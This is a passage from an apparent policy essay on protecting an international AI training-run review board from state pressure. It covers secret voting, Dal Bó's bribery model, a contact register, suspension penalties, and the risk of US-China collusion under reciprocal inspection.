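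International courts combine rules on reappointment and disclosure of votes in different ways. The European Court of Human Rights reveals judges' positions, but its judges can no longer be reappointed. The Court of Justice of the European Union allows reappointment every six years but keeps votes secret. The International Court of Justice reveals votes and allows re-election, so on this theory it should be the least independent of the three. Dunoff and Pollack give priority to independence and generally favor combining it with transparency.

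Secret votes protect judges less than one might expect. *Shaping the Bench* examined all 248 possible reappointments at the EU court from 1952 to 2020 and found that judges were less likely to keep their posts when the government deciding on reappointment was ideologically distant from the one that first chose them. Governments could not see the judges' votes, so they apparently relied on what they knew of a judge's background. Formal rules can also fail against a sufficiently determined government. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* reports a critic's examples of this from Colombia and Venezuela, and examples from Costa Rica and Argentina of accountable courts that still gained some independence.

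By the trilemma's logic, a board whose members serve non-renewable terms could safely publish their votes. That is less convincing for AI reviewers, because State A could still act against a reviewer's family or passport after the board had given up its power over her career. She would be safer if State A didn't know how she had voted. She could then tell the official that she had voted yes, and he couldn't check.

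*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows how cheaply an outsider can buy a committee's decision when it can see individual votes. Suppose State A promises each of nine reviewers one dollar for voting yes, plus full compensation for the harm she expects from the run if her vote is decisive. A reviewer who cares only about the outcome will vote yes, because she gains a dollar if her vote changes nothing and is compensated for her loss if it changes the result. All nine vote yes, so no single vote is decisive and State A pays only nine dollars.

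The trick works under any majority rule short of unanimity. It becomes more expensive if members dislike voting the wrong way even when their votes change nothing, and an oath could help create that dislike. Secret voting also raises the price, because the outsider can then base payments only on the result. In one version of the model, each of three members loses 10 if a bad project passes and 2 if she loses her post over it. Buying the committee then costs 6 when votes are public and 24 when they are secret.

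Public votes have an advantage in Dal Bó's model when the people watching are well informed and can remove members who vote badly. On an AI board, State A would watch the reviewer's vote most closely, and it wants her to vote the wrong way, which is a reason to keep votes secret. But if State A could learn the votes by spying, Dal Bó's reasoning would support publishing them so that everyone else could see them too. A state able to train frontier models may well have an intelligence service capable of such spying.

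Dal Bó also suggests letting members vote secretly beforehand on whether to require unanimity. That would defeat the one-dollar trick, because every yes vote would then be decisive and State A would have to pay for each one. If a single member could demand unanimity, each would in effect have a veto, so the board should probably require several members to request it.

The vote count has to be secret as well. If the board announced that it had refused State A's request by nine votes to none, everyone would know how the reviewer from State A had voted. The board could instead publish one unsigned decision with full reasons and no count. Researchers could not then measure national bias as they do at the International Court of Justice. The board could give a sealed record of the votes to an outside examiner who reported only general patterns, but governments would then have a reason to press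 the examiner too.

### A register of contacts and a penalty for pressure

With a register, reviewers would have to record every contact from a government or company about a pending request. The US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone and broadcasting companies, similarly requires anyone who argues a case to its officials in private to file a public summary in many of its proceedings. If three members of an AI board recorded calls from the same ministry in one week, their records together would be better evidence of pressure than any one record alone.

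State A could get around a narrow rule by asking the reviewer's old professor to call her. The duty should therefore cover anyone who raises a pending request, whether or not they claim to speak for a government. This might make reviewers wary of ordinary technical conversations, so a quick entry form would be important.

The treaty could also suspend a request if a state is proven to have pressured a reviewer to help it. Under a roughly equivalent rule in EU procurement law, a public authority can exclude a bidder who has tried to influence its decision improperly. Suspension would suit AI because the penalty grows with the value of the run. In the earlier example, State A had a 5% chance of changing the result, a 30% chance of exposure and a fixed loss of 100 if exposed, so pressure was worthwhile once the prize exceeded 600. Suppose State A would also lose a quarter of the prize if its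 request were suspended. For a prize of 1,000, pressing a reviewer would then bring an average gain of 50 and an average loss of 105, and at these odds the loss would exceed the gain for a prize of any size.

Suspension deters crude threats much better than it deters quiet hints, such as a remark over dinner. A government would still gain from a hint with a 3% chance of exposure if the prize were worth more than about 70.

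A rival of State A could also fake a threatening message to get a run it feared suspended. A small panel of judges from uninvolved countries should therefore decide whether the pressure was real, with a short deadline and a high standard of proof. If the treaty made suspension automatic once the panel found real pressure, the Director-General would not have to choose whether to confront State A.

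Suspension makes no sense when the pressure comes from an opponent of the request. If State B threatens reviewers to stop State A's run, suspending the run gives State B what it wanted. The penalty should instead apply to State B's own requests. A state that plans no requests would lose nothing, so the treaty would need another penalty for it, perhaps a temporary loss of its vote in the body that elects the reviewers.

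### Inspectors who openly represent the United States and China

The November agreement does without many of these safeguards because its American and Chinese inspectors do not have to be neutral. Both must approve a run, so each can catch what the other overlooks or excuses.

The two governments may find this easier to accept than a board of independent experts. Each needs to trust only its own people and can replace an inspector whose work it doubts. The design also makes good use of scarce specialists, since a scientist from a national laboratory can serve without pretending to have left it. Scher and colleagues point to the INF and START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's missiles. START I alone led to hundreds of on-site inspections in its first few years.

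Those inspectors mostly compared what they found with declared numbers and agreed limits. FLOP counts and approved training methods can be checked the same way, but whether a new model will be safe is much more a matter of opinion. A government could give a respectable technical reason for refusing a rival's run, and a reviewer under pressure could give one for approving a run. If each power refused a harmless run 20% of the time for political reasons, independently of the other, 36% of harmless runs would be blocked. With five powers holding vetoes, 67% would be. Adding members to the Executive Council would make the system fairer to other states but more prone to deadlock.

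The opposite danger is that the two governments strike a bargain. Suppose Washington wants an exemption for a training run of 3×10^25 FLOP and Beijing wants one for a similar run. Each can drop its objection if the other does the same. Neither falls behind, and the rest of the world shares the risk of two large runs. The Director-General would still have to call both runs safe, but the same two governments control who holds that post. All this could happen without any reviewer breaking an oath. A register of improper contacts would not record the deal either, because the system is supposed to work through negotiation between the two governments.

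Other states would have few ways to check such a deal. The Council may invite selected governments to its discussions and give them sensitive information, but it doesn't have to, and they have no vote. India or Brazil would have to trust that American and Chinese interests differed enough for each to expose the other's mistakes. That is reasonable when either the United States or China is trying to get ahead, but not when both want to build.

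The founders could combine the two designs. National inspectors would check the code and the size of a run, sworn reviewers from several countries would decide whether it was safe enough for an exemption, and either group could refuse. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would then also need the reviewers' approval, and if the board were captured, two suspicious governments could still block a run. The combined system would block more runs, including some useful ones, and the reviewers would need protection from both powers.
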